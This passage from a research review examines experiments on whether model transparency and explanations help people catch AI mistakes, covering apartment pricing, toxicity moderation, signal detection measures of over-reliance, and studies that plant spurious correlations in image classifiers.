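The researchers also changed the measure. They now subtracted the model's prediction from the person's price and kept the sign, so that going above the model no longer counted as correcting it. These are the average final prices:

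| | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Model's displayed prediction | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Clear, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Black box, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Clear, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Black box, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people with the clear model stayed about $110,000 closer to the bad prediction on both apartments than people with the black-box model did (t(393) = −3.65 and t(395) = −3.51, both p < 0.001). With the warning, the two groups did not differ significantly on either apartment (p = 0.996 for the larger and p = 0.10 for the smaller). The warning lowered people's price estimates for both apartments (t(791) = −4.72 and t(795) = −5.00, both p < 0.001).

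The harm from transparency is therefore fairly well established for apartments of this kind. It appeared with both New York prices and typical US prices, and with and without the guessing step. In the fourth experiment, it also appeared on a measure that counts only movement in the right direction.

Everyone followed the model too far, including the people who had the warning. If the 726-square-foot apartment would really sell for about $850,000, like the one-bathroom apartment from the training set, then the displayed prediction is $650,000 too high. The people who had the warning went only $230,000 below it, about a third of what they should have.

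### Does the fourth experiment confirm the overload explanation?

Clear models still misled people after the guessing step was removed, so this harm doesn't depend on people seeing their own guess on the screen. Participants still saw the model's prediction, which probably acted as an anchor too, but it was the same for everyone and can't by itself explain a difference between the clear and black-box models. Anchoring on the guess may still have added to the harm in the first two experiments. To measure how much, the researchers would have had to include the guessing step for only some participants.

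Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the results support their information-overload explanation and that the warning helps people notice what they would otherwise miss. This seems too strong. The warning points out two facts and includes an instruction to use them in the answer, so it would probably have worked whatever had caused people to miss these facts. Anyone who follows that instruction will lower their price, whether or not the coefficients had overwhelmed them.

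The warning also seems to have helped participants with a black box, who had no coefficients to overwhelm them. With the warning, their average price was $50,000 lower for the larger apartment and $80,000 lower for the smaller one. The second difference is hard to attribute to chance, so the warning did something besides relieve the overload that a clear model is supposed to cause.

At least one good rival explanation follows from the argument that kept Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues from predicting a direction. Someone who sees that the model has added $350,000 for each of three bathrooms has a reason for the high price. They may have noticed the three bathrooms and decided that this is what bathrooms cost in Manhattan. Someone with a black box sees only a surprising number and has to judge it against the apartment. On this account, the clear model does harm because its reasoning is persuasive,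 and the warning helps because people learn from it that the reason doesn't apply here.

The display in the fourth experiment fits this account at least as well as it fits overload. The clear two-feature model puts only three more numbers on the screen, and one of them is the dollar amount added per bathroom, so it would be a little odd if the formula made people overlook the bathrooms. A modified version of the overload account could still be right. The formula leaves out bedrooms, so people who concentrate on it might see the three bathrooms but miss the single bedroom, which is what makes three bathrooms so strange.

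A memory question, which the experiments didn't include, might have helped to separate these explanations. If people with a clear model couldn't recall afterwards how many bedrooms and bathrooms the apartment had, that would point to overload or misplaced attention. If they remembered both but had still accepted the price, that would point to persuasion.

### Whether the warning removed the harm

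The fourth experiment found a significant effect of transparency without the warning and a non-significant one with it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues write that the difference disappeared with the warning, but these two results don't show that the warning changed the effect. Two effects can be almost the same size even if one falls just above the threshold for significance and the other just below. Showing a change requires testing the interaction, meaning whether the effect of transparency differed with and without the warning, and the paper doesn't report that test.

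The published averages and test statistics are enough for a rough version:

| | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from the clear model, no warning | $110,000 | $110,000 |
| Harm from the clear model, warning | $0 | $50,000 |
| Reduction with the warning | $110,000 | $60,000 |
| Approximate standard error of the reduction | $44,000 | $44,000 |

The warning very likely reduced the harm for the larger apartment, where the reduction is about 2.5 standard errors. The reduction for the smaller apartment is about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the harm that remained on the smaller apartment runs from slightly below zero to about $110,000, so the warning could have removed all of the harm or none of it.

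The weaker result comes from the apartment with the stranger layout, which doesn't fit the overload explanation well. Perhaps fewer people needed a warning there because three bathrooms in 350 square feet are obviously absurd. But then the clear model should have done less harm there without a warning, and it didn't. With only two apartments, the gap between $0 and $50,000 may well be noise.

Based on these results, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest three ideas for future tests. Designers could train a second model to flag unusual cases, ask people for their own estimate before showing them the model, or hide the model's internals until someone asks for them. The experiments provide some support for the first two ideas but no direct evidence about the third.

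The experiment tested the warning under favorable conditions. It appeared only on apartments that the model badly overpriced, so it was never a false alarm. An automatic detector would flag some unusual apartments that the model prices correctly, and people might learn to ignore it. It would also miss mistakes on apartments that look normal. For example, the ordinary apartment between the two invented ones had sold for $1,170,000, while the formula gives $878,000, and nothing about its layout would have triggered a warning.

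### Three apartments and one coefficient

These results come from about 3,200 people given a clear or black-box model, but they cover only three unusual apartments, two of them invented. All three had one bedroom and too many bathrooms, and the model overpriced them for the same reason. Recruiting more people would make the results for these apartments more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the results hold for other mistakes.

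Further experiments could test other kinds of mistakes. A model can price an apartment too low, ignore something important like a huge maintenance fee, or be wrong for reasons that nothing on the screen reveals. Transparency might help with some of these and hurt with others. The planted mistakes arguably made it hard for clear models to show an advantage, because people could spot them from the facts about the apartment alone, and participants with a black box had those facts too. Seeing the coefficients should be most useful when the fault is visible only in the coefficients.

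Transparency worked well for the researchers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the unusual apartments after seeing from the regression that it would place an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. They understood regression coefficients and were looking for flaws, whereas their participants were laypeople on a website, paid a dollar or two to estimate prices. Most of the participants had probably never had a reason to check a formula for weaknesses.

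Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They tested one kind of user, one kind of model and one subject area, and each person took part in only one short session. They suggest that results may differ for experts, other models or fields such as medicine. They also didn't interview participants or ask them to think aloud, so they can't say what participants were thinking.

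That last limit affects what "detecting a mistake" can mean here. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that a participant who corrects a prediction need not understand why the model got it wrong. Someone can lower the predicted price by $300,000 because $1.5 million sounds like too much for a one-bedroom apartment, without suspecting that the bathroom coefficient caused the error. Making that correction would leave them no better prepared for the next apartment with too many bathrooms.

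## Accepting or rejecting individual answers in other tasks

In the apartment experiments, people could move their estimates part of the way towards the model's price. A moderator deciding whether to remove a comment can only accept the model's answer or reject it.

### Two acceptance rates

To judge how well people use a model's answers, researchers need to measure both how often people accept its correct answers and how often they accept its wrong ones (over-reliance).

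Suppose people judge whether 100 hotel reviews are genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that judges 80 of them correctly. Because there are only two possible answers, a person who rejects a wrong answer gets the right one.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Reviews judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 64 of 80 (80%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 64 + 14 = 78 |
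| With an explanation | 68 of 80 (85%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 68 + 10 = 78 |

The explanation led people to accept four more correct answers and four more wrong ones. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the explanation had no effect.

Signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception, separates two things that could have changed here. It assumes that each answer seems more or less believable to a person, that correct answers seem more believable on average, and that the person accepts every answer above some cut-off. The distance between the two averages, *d′*, measures how well the person can tell right answers from wrong ones. The position of the cut-off, *c*, measures their general readiness to accept, with lower values for people who accept more. If *H* is the share of correct answers accepted and *F* the share of wrong ones, then

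*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × (z(*H*) + z(*F*))

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. In the example, *d′* falls from 1.37 to 1.04 and *c* falls from −0.16 to −0.52. People became readier to accept and also worse at telling right from wrong. Accuracy stayed flat because the AI is right four times out of five, which rewards anyone who leans towards acceptance.

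The same arithmetic can make a useless explanation look helpful. If people had accepted 85% of the correct answers with *d′* unchanged at 1.37, they would have accepted about 37% of the wrong ones and judged between 80 and 81 reviews correctly. Their accuracy would have risen by more than two points, even though they were no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) object to grading people by outcomes in this way. Two loan applications can be identical and get the same advice from the AI, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. Graded by outcomes, accepting the advice was right in one case and wrong in the other. They would rather ask whether people, given what they knew, relied on whoever was more likely to be correct. That standard is fairer to an individual making one decision, but the two rates are still informative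 across many decisions because random assignment spreads the bad luck evenly over the conditions.

Their other objection applies when there are more than two possible answers. Imagine that Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 classes. On their own, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. The AI helping them is right only 10% of the time, but both can always tell when it is. Both therefore have ideal acceptance rates, 100% for right answers and 0% for wrong ones. Yet Avery gets 82% of the images right and Blake 55%, because after rejecting the AI's answer they still have to find the right one themselves.

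### Toxic comments and a model worse than its users

When a model is better than the people using it, anything that persuades them to copy it will improve their accuracy. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) avoided this problem in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* by choosing cases on which the model did badly.

Carton and colleagues took 96 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and had 108 people rate how toxic each one was. Another 480 people predicted those ratings. For each of 48 comments, they chose whether a small minority, a minority, a majority or a large majority had called it toxic, and they earned five cents for each correct choice. The researchers had deliberately included many comments that their neural network misjudged, so it picked the right option only 37.5% of the time. The instructions included a warning that the model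 was not entirely reliable.

The explanations highlighted in red the words that the model had treated as toxic. When the model considered a comment harmless, it highlighted little or nothing. There were 80 people in each condition:

| What people saw | Accuracy | Agreement with the model | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments flagged | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
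| Highlights only | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction only | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

Seeing the prediction made people agree with the model more, whether it was right or wrong. Adding highlights did not significantly change accuracy or agreement. Two other styles of highlighting, one marking only the most toxic passage and one marking single words based on a simpler model, did no better. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in accuracy, so it could easily have missed a two-point change.

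The highlights did affect which mistakes people made, but the change was statistically significant only when the highlights appeared without a prediction. People then missed more toxic comments (p = 0.004) and flagged fewer harmless ones (p = 0.034). A signal detection analysis of the group averages, with toxicity as the signal, shows that people's ability to tell toxic comments from harmless ones barely changed (*d′* went from 1.51 to 1.49), but they became less ready to call anything toxic. Carton and colleagues suspect that people concentrated on the red words and overlooked toxicity elsewhere in the comment.

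Carton and colleagues also conclude that explanations reduced the effort of the task, which they measured by time. Seeing the prediction had slowed people down by almost two seconds per comment, and adding highlights removed that delay (p = 0.032). But people with highlights weren't significantly faster than those who had no help. Some of the time saved may have come from skipping text that wasn't highlighted, and for a moderator that wouldn't be worth the risk of missing something.

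A different kind of explanation worked better on a similar task. Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023), in *BIASX*, asked 454 people to moderate 30 posts, 20 of which a toxicity classifier had misjudged. For each post, some participants read a sentence naming the group it targeted and the stereotype it implied. Sentences written by experts raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on subtly toxic posts and 7.7 points on posts that only looked toxic. Sentences written by the language model GPT-3.5 raised accuracy on the subtly toxic posts by 2.4 points.

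However, these sentences more or less give the answer. One example reads "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate", which implies that the post is harmless. The experts' sentences were always correct, so the larger gains show that people benefit from good advice but not whether they can catch bad advice. GPT-3.5 was right about only 60% of the subtly toxic posts. When it wrongly described one as harmless, 39.8% of people judged that post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who had no explanation.

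### Teams in which people and the AI are equally good

Carton's model was too weak for people to gain much from it. In most earlier studies, the AI was so much better than its users that they would have done best to copy it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, aimed for an AI between these extremes. They wanted to know whether explanations help people and an AI achieve complementary performance, which means doing better together than either does alone.

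The researchers recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether 50 beer reviews were positive, doing the same for 50 book reviews, and answering 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people had been in pilot studies. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. For reviews, participants earned a bonus only if they got more than 90% right, so they couldn't earn it by copying the AI's answers.

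The comparison condition was also more demanding than usual because it showed the AI's confidence (its estimate of the chance that its answer was right) along with the answer. Other conditions added an explanation, such as highlighted words in the reviews or a short argument for an answer to a logic question. About 100 people took part in each condition, and after each case they learned whether they had been right.

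People working alone were 82% accurate on beer reviews. They reached 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words (p = 0.24). On all three tasks, people with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but no explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing just the AI's answer and confidence.

The two acceptance rates help to explain this. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The review tasks had 42 correct AI answers and 8 wrong ones, so a one-point rise in acceptance of the correct answers offsets a five-point rise in acceptance of the wrong ones.

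On the book reviews, the explanation instead made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly on their own. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. That is a guess made after the fact, but the results are still a warning that the same highlighting method can have opposite effects on two sets of reviews.

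Bansal and colleagues also tried to make people more sceptical when the AI was more likely to be wrong. When the AI's confidence was below a threshold of about 89%, the display showed evidence for both answers. People agreed with the AI less in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. One reason may be that the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews below the threshold, so anyone who distrusted it there would also have rejected many correct answers.

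Explanations written by one of the researchers did not raise accuracy either, although people liked them. On beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw the researcher's version of this two-sided display found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

### When trust points to the worse explanation

The food experiments by Buçinca and colleagues showed that people's preference between two explanations depended on whether they were predicting the AI's answer or making their own decision about a plate's fat content. Their figures also show how much a single accuracy score can hide. The AI was wrong about 6 of the 24 plates. In the real decision, 65 people used both explanations, each for half of the plates:

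| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 78% | 81% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 37% | 52% |
| *d′*, from these averages | 1.10 | 0.83 |
| *c*, from these averages | −0.22 | −0.46 |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |

Overall accuracy and acceptance of correct answers did not differ significantly between the two explanations, but people accepted significantly fewer wrong answers when shown the similar plates (p = 0.01). Since 63% preferred the ingredient list, a designer who chose by asking users would have picked the explanation that led people to accept more wrong answers.

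In the simplified task, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. They were right 64% of the time with either explanation, so this task would not have revealed the difference in performance.

Buçinca and colleagues think that predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, while people making their own decision can ignore it. Another small study of theirs fits this account: when 11 people made the real decision while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the prediction task. Thinking aloud might likewise have changed how people behaved in the apartment experiments.

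The study also found that people with explanations were more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answers (74% versus 68%, p = 0.02). This result is weaker than it looks because it compares 65 people with 19, and the published statistics indicate that the test treated their 2,016 answers as independent. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly the same design and report that the main results replicated.

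### A bike-rental model with deliberate weaknesses

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can learn a model's weaknesses and correct for them. Its 42 participants predicted hourly bike rentals, so they could adjust the model's number instead of accepting or rejecting it. The researchers had weakened the model by training it on only a small part of the data, so it had picked up odd patterns, such as higher demand in strong wind.

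All participants saw charts of how much each feature, such as temperature or time of day, added to a prediction. One group could also ask a chat assistant about the charts, and the other had written questions and answers. The experiment had two phases:

1. Participants made 16 predictions with this help and learned the true number of rentals each time. The model was accurate on eight of these cases and poor on the other eight.
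2. They made predictions for a similar set of cases without the help or the feedback, for a bonus of up to £8.

In the second phase, people's estimates were off by 99.3 rentals on average, while the model's were off by 120.6 (p < 0.001). But because both groups saw the charts, the study can't show that the charts caused the improvement. Participants could have learned from the feedback, or used their own knowledge that few people cycle in a storm. Simply combining the model's prediction with an independent guess also tends to reduce error. Kruschel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes, and they plan a study with a black-box condition.

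Some evidence suggests that people learned about the model itself. When asked to pick the ranges of a feature where the model was most wrong, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. They scored 48% on questions about how the model worked, compared with 20% for guessing. But common sense could also have helped them answer some of these questions.

The chat assistant made no statistically significant difference. Its users missed by 100.7 rentals, and those with the written guidance missed by 97.9 (p = 0.64). Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a much larger sample to change this, but that seems too confident. Their figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 10 rentals better with the chat assistant to about 15 worse. People beat the model by only 21 rentals, so a difference large enough to matter is still possible.

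### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that so many of these results are disappointing because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people check whether the answer is right. Knowing how the model reached the answer is usually not enough.

Their main example is a maze. An AI answers that there is a way through and highlights a path. Finding a path may take a long time, but anyone can follow the highlighted one and see whether it crosses a wall. People can therefore benefit even from an AI that is less accurate than they are. The check can confirm the AI's answer but can't refute it, since a faulty path doesn't prove that the maze has no solution.

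The same explanation format can let people check an answer in one task but not in another. They can check where Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted source, but they can't check whether a film review is positive from a few highlighted words of praise, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Similarly, they can't work out how many people found a comment toxic from red highlighting on a rude word, or what an apartment sold for from the coefficient for bathrooms.

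Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed checking:

| | Results | Complementary performance |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation allows checking | 5 | All 5 |
| Explanation does not allow checking | 24 | 3, and these also occurred without the explanation |

This pattern is weaker evidence than an experiment, because Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were known. Checkability also varies with the task, so people may find it easier to improve on an AI in mazes for other reasons. For example, a maze has a definite solution, while nobody can be sure whether a defendant will reoffend. One of the five successes is also doubtful, because Bansal's team, which included both Fok and Weld, had earlier listed that study of trivia questions among those without complementary performance.

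The food experiment is also hard to classify. Fok and Weld put it in the group that does not allow checking, which fits the finding that people with explanations did no better overall than the AI alone. But both kinds of explanation, pictures of similar plates and ingredient lists, could expose a mistake. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the pictures revealed the error. People caught more errors with pictures than with ingredient lists, so it seems to matter how easy checking is, as well as whether it is possible. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating checkability as a matter of degree, although that makes their theory harder to test.

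Heat maps, a form of feature attribution that usually counts as showing how a model works, can also improve decisions. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), domain experts worked with either a black-box AI or one that displayed heat maps. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate was five times lower with heat maps. This may fit the checkability account, because an inspector can look at the spot a heat map marks and see whether there is a defect.

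On balance, the idea that explanations help only when they let people check an answer accounts for the null results better than the idea that people need a clearer view of the model. This applies only to single decisions, since Fok and Weld accept that explanations may help people find flaws in a whole model.

### What the averages show

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two did better alone.

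People and AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less emphasis on explanations. That advice goes a little beyond their evidence, because the studies they compared may differ in many ways besides whether the AI gave explanations.

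In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) more directly compared people who had an AI with explanations to people who had only the AI's answers. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) The analysis combined 27 articles, with 7,706 participants in total, on tasks with a fixed set of answers. Explanations improved performance slightly on average, and no type of explanation was significantly better than the others. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true effect may be even smaller.

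Even a real average gain in accuracy would not show that explanations help people catch mistakes. When the AI is more accurate than its users, an explanation that only makes them more likely to accept its answers will raise their accuracy, as it did with the hotel reviews. To settle this, a meta-analysis would have to pool acceptance rates for correct and incorrect AI answers separately.

The averages may be weak partly because participants can rarely learn when the AI is reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's results. When people received both explanations and feedback on the outcome, they tended to do better with the AI than either the people or the AI did alone. With explanations but no feedback, the combination tended to do worse than the better of the two. This is again a comparison between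 studies, and its conclusions are tentative. Bansal and colleagues gave every participant feedback after each case, and explanations still brought no improvement over showing the AI's confidence alone.

### How much an ideal user could gain

An explanation may fail to help because people didn't use it well or because it contained no useful information. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, separate these two causes by calculating how well an ideal user could do. This user knows exactly how often each piece of information occurs with each true answer, and always makes the choice with the best expected result.

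Guo and colleagues begin by showing that an ideal user who has the facts of the case and the model's prediction learns nothing new from the model's explanation, because the model computes the explanation from those two things. Explanations can help real people only because people don't extract all the information from the facts.

The benchmark therefore has three parts:

- The theoretic value is the gap between an ideal user who knows all the facts of each case and one who knows only how common each answer is. If it is small, no explanation can help much.
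- The human-complementary value is what remains to be gained once the ideal user has the decisions that people make without the explanation. Researchers can also work out how much of this the explanation would supply by itself.
- The behavioural value is the difference that the explanation makes to real people in an experiment.

Suppose people classify 100 reviews and get 80 right. The AI's highlights are strong on 80 of the reviews, of which people get 68 right, and weak on the other 20, of which people get 12 right. An ideal user who sees only people's answers and the strength of the highlights can't improve on 80. People are less accurate when the highlights are weak, but they are still right more often than not, so reversing those answers would lower the score.

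Now suppose that people are right on 74 of the reviews with strong highlights and only 6 of those with weak ones. The ideal user would reverse the answers with weak highlights, getting 14 of them right instead of 6, and score 88, so in this case the highlights add eight points.

Guo and colleagues applied the benchmark to the two review tasks from Bansal's experiment. Almost none of the explanations added information beyond what people's own decisions already contained. The explanations also barely changed real accuracy, with effects ranging from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of one. Participants therefore don't seem to have failed to use helpful explanations. Guo and colleagues add that the benchmark would have predicted this result in advance, though they did the calculation several years after the experiment was published.

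They also reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which people had more to gain. Heat maps raised accuracy by 10 points, but heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals overlap. Random highlighting contains no information about what the model did, so most of the gain may not have come from the content of the explanation.

For text and images, the benchmark is only an estimate. Almost no two reviews are identical, so researchers must group similar ones before counting how often each answer is correct, and the estimate depends partly on the grouping. Guo and colleagues choose the grouping by testing it on held-out data.

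They also reject Fok and Weld's claim that explanations have to let people check the answer, because an explanation can be useful when combined with other information. In the invented example, weak highlights don't let anyone check the answer for a single review, yet an ideal user can tell from them which answers to reverse. The objection is sound in theory, but in practice people would have to discover that their own judgement is usually wrong when the highlights are weak, which they could hardly do without feedback on many cases.

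## Finding out that a whole model is flawed

Fok and Weld's doubts about explanations concern single decisions. Recognising that a whole model has learned a bad rule is a different task, which the apartment experiments didn't test. Participants could lower an absurdly high price estimate without suspecting that the model's bathroom coefficient was wrong.

A bad rule may still give the right answer in every case a person sees. Suppose a classifier calls an animal a wolf whenever the photograph contains snow. If every wolf in the test photographs stands in snow and no dog does, the classifier will score 100%, but it will mislabel any dog photographed in snow. Test accuracy can't reveal a flaw that no test case triggers, but explanations might, because they can show what the classifier based its answer on.

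### How researchers plant a flaw

To score people on finding a fault, researchers have to know that it is there, so they usually build it in. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, sort such faults by where they enter:

- **The training data.** Researchers can put every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest, so that the background gives away the answer. This is a spurious correlation, a link that holds in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. They can also swap the labels on some of the examples, so that some dogs count as birds.
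- **The model.** They can reset some of a neural network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to starting values.
- **The inputs at the time of use.** They can give the model cases unlike any it trained on, such as breeds of dog that are not among its possible answers.

A network may not learn to use a planted cue, so researchers also have to check that it does. Adebayo and colleagues tested their bird-and-dog classifier on backgrounds without animals, and it still sorted 97% of them by the planted rule.

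In a follow-up study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) defined a "spurious score" to measure how strongly a model relies on a cue linked with a class. They add the cue to images that lack it and that the model does not already assign to that class, and the score is the share that switch to the class. Suppose a model estimates age from hand X-rays, and all the youngest children's X-rays carried a hospital tag in training. If adding the tag to 100 X-rays of older patients makes the model assign 90 of them to the youngest group, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model flawed if it scored above 0.85, and sound if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class tested.

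### Wolves in the snow

The best-known positive result comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

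The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers but no explanations. The classifier got eight right and misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions.

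| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The rise from 12 to 25 can't plausibly be due to chance, but LIME may not have caused all of it. No group answered a second time without seeing explanations, and students asked the same question twice could infer that there was more to find. The classifier's two mistakes were also exactly the cases that reveal its rule. Because the students never judged a sound classifier, the experiment can't show whether LIME's highlights would have lowered their trust in a good one too.

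*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a later version of the experiment with better controls. One group learned about a husky-or-wolf classifier with explanations, another without, and a third with placebo explanations, which highlighted the visually striking parts of each photograph but carried no information about the model. People given the placebo were worse at predicting the classifier's answers than people given no explanation. It therefore seems unlikely that just any highlighting would help by making people study the photographs harder.

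Ribeiro and colleagues also asked workers on Mechanical Turk to choose the better of two text classifiers. Both sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The researchers trained the first on the raw posts, including authors' names and header lines that happened to go with one topic, and the second on posts with many such clues removed.

| | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
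|---|---|---|
| Trained on the raw posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The usual test accuracy was higher for the worse of the two classifiers. Participants instead saw explanations from both, side by side, with up to six words for each of six posts. With about 100 people in each setting, most chose the better classifier. LIME worked better than a simpler method that removed influential words one at a time. Choosing posts whose explanations covered many different words also worked better than choosing posts at random.

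In a third test, workers read LIME's explanations of the worse classifier and marked words for it to ignore. After three rounds, which took under 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers did better on the new web pages. The workers knew nothing about machine learning, but they could tell that an author's name has little to do with religion.

These results are encouraging, but comparing two models is easier than judging one. A person choosing between classifiers only has to see which one makes its predictions for less sensible reasons, whereas a company deciding whether to release a model often has nothing to compare it with.

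### Quality testers who went by the labels

In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues gave people that harder job. They asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company selling classifiers of dog breeds. Participants saw photographs, the model's answers, and heat maps of the pixels that had mattered most. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The heat maps came from three feature attribution methods, and these are some of the median ratings:

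| Planted fault | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Misleading background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong labels in training | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants also rejected the model with reset weights and the one tested on unfamiliar breeds. But for every model they firmly rejected, they mostly cited the predicted breed as their reason and rarely mentioned the heat maps. Testers who recognize a dog can tell from an incorrect breed label that something is wrong, even without an explanation.

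Participants handled the misleading background least well of the faults. Most correctly reported that the heat map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, but some of them still recommended the model for sale. The ratings varied widely.

The heat maps were also most informative about this fault. In separate measurements on the bird-and-dog classifier, Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps highlighted the planted background. But for images with the wrong training label, the maps looked much the same as they did with the right one, so even an expert could have learned little from them. Some attribution methods also produced nearly identical maps after the researchers reset the upper layers of a network.

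Every tester had heat maps, so the study doesn't show how people would have rated the models without them. Adebayo and colleagues add that people may have relied on the labels because they know something about dogs. Testers of a model that reads X-rays might have to rely more on the explanation, or might have less information to judge the model by.

### Knowing what to look for

The 2022 follow-up included a group without explanations and tested the effect of a hint. Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. At random, some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals and the others did not. They again rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5, using one of three kinds of explanation or none:

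- SmoothGrad, which produces heat maps.
- TCAV, which measures how far an answer depends on a concept that the user has specified, such as stripes.
- Influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on an answer.

| | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
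| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without the warning, and that only TCAV was effective with it. That conclusion holds only if "effective" means that people clearly rejected the flawed model. Without the warning, people gave the sound and flawed models the same median rating when they saw no explanation, but rated the flawed model a point lower with SmoothGrad or TCAV. That looks like a weak sign of detection, though medians on a five-point scale are crude and a rating of 3 wouldn't keep many models from being released.

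Influence functions also lowered the flawed model's rating, but they lowered the sound model's rating by the same amount. In a study that tested only flawed models, this would have looked like a success.

A hint matters partly because of how the methods work. TCAV can test for a hospital tag only if someone has thought to ask about tags, and a heat map can highlight a tag only if the image contains one. Heat maps also marked the tag even when the model did not rely on it. All three kinds of method worked poorly on a blurred background, which is already hard to see.

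*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this and argues that some explanations can reveal a cue nobody has named. Its evidence is a computed measure of how much information the explanations carry, so it doesn't show whether people would notice the cue. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for interpretability methods.

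People seem to do well when they know what a correct explanation should look like. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, showed 713 people blurred photographs with a box that supposedly marked the face an image classifier had found. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. Their corrections were generally good, and it made little difference whether most of the errors came early or late. The classifier was fictitious, but the results suggest that people may have less trouble reading a display than knowing what it should show.

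### Data scientists and familiar tools

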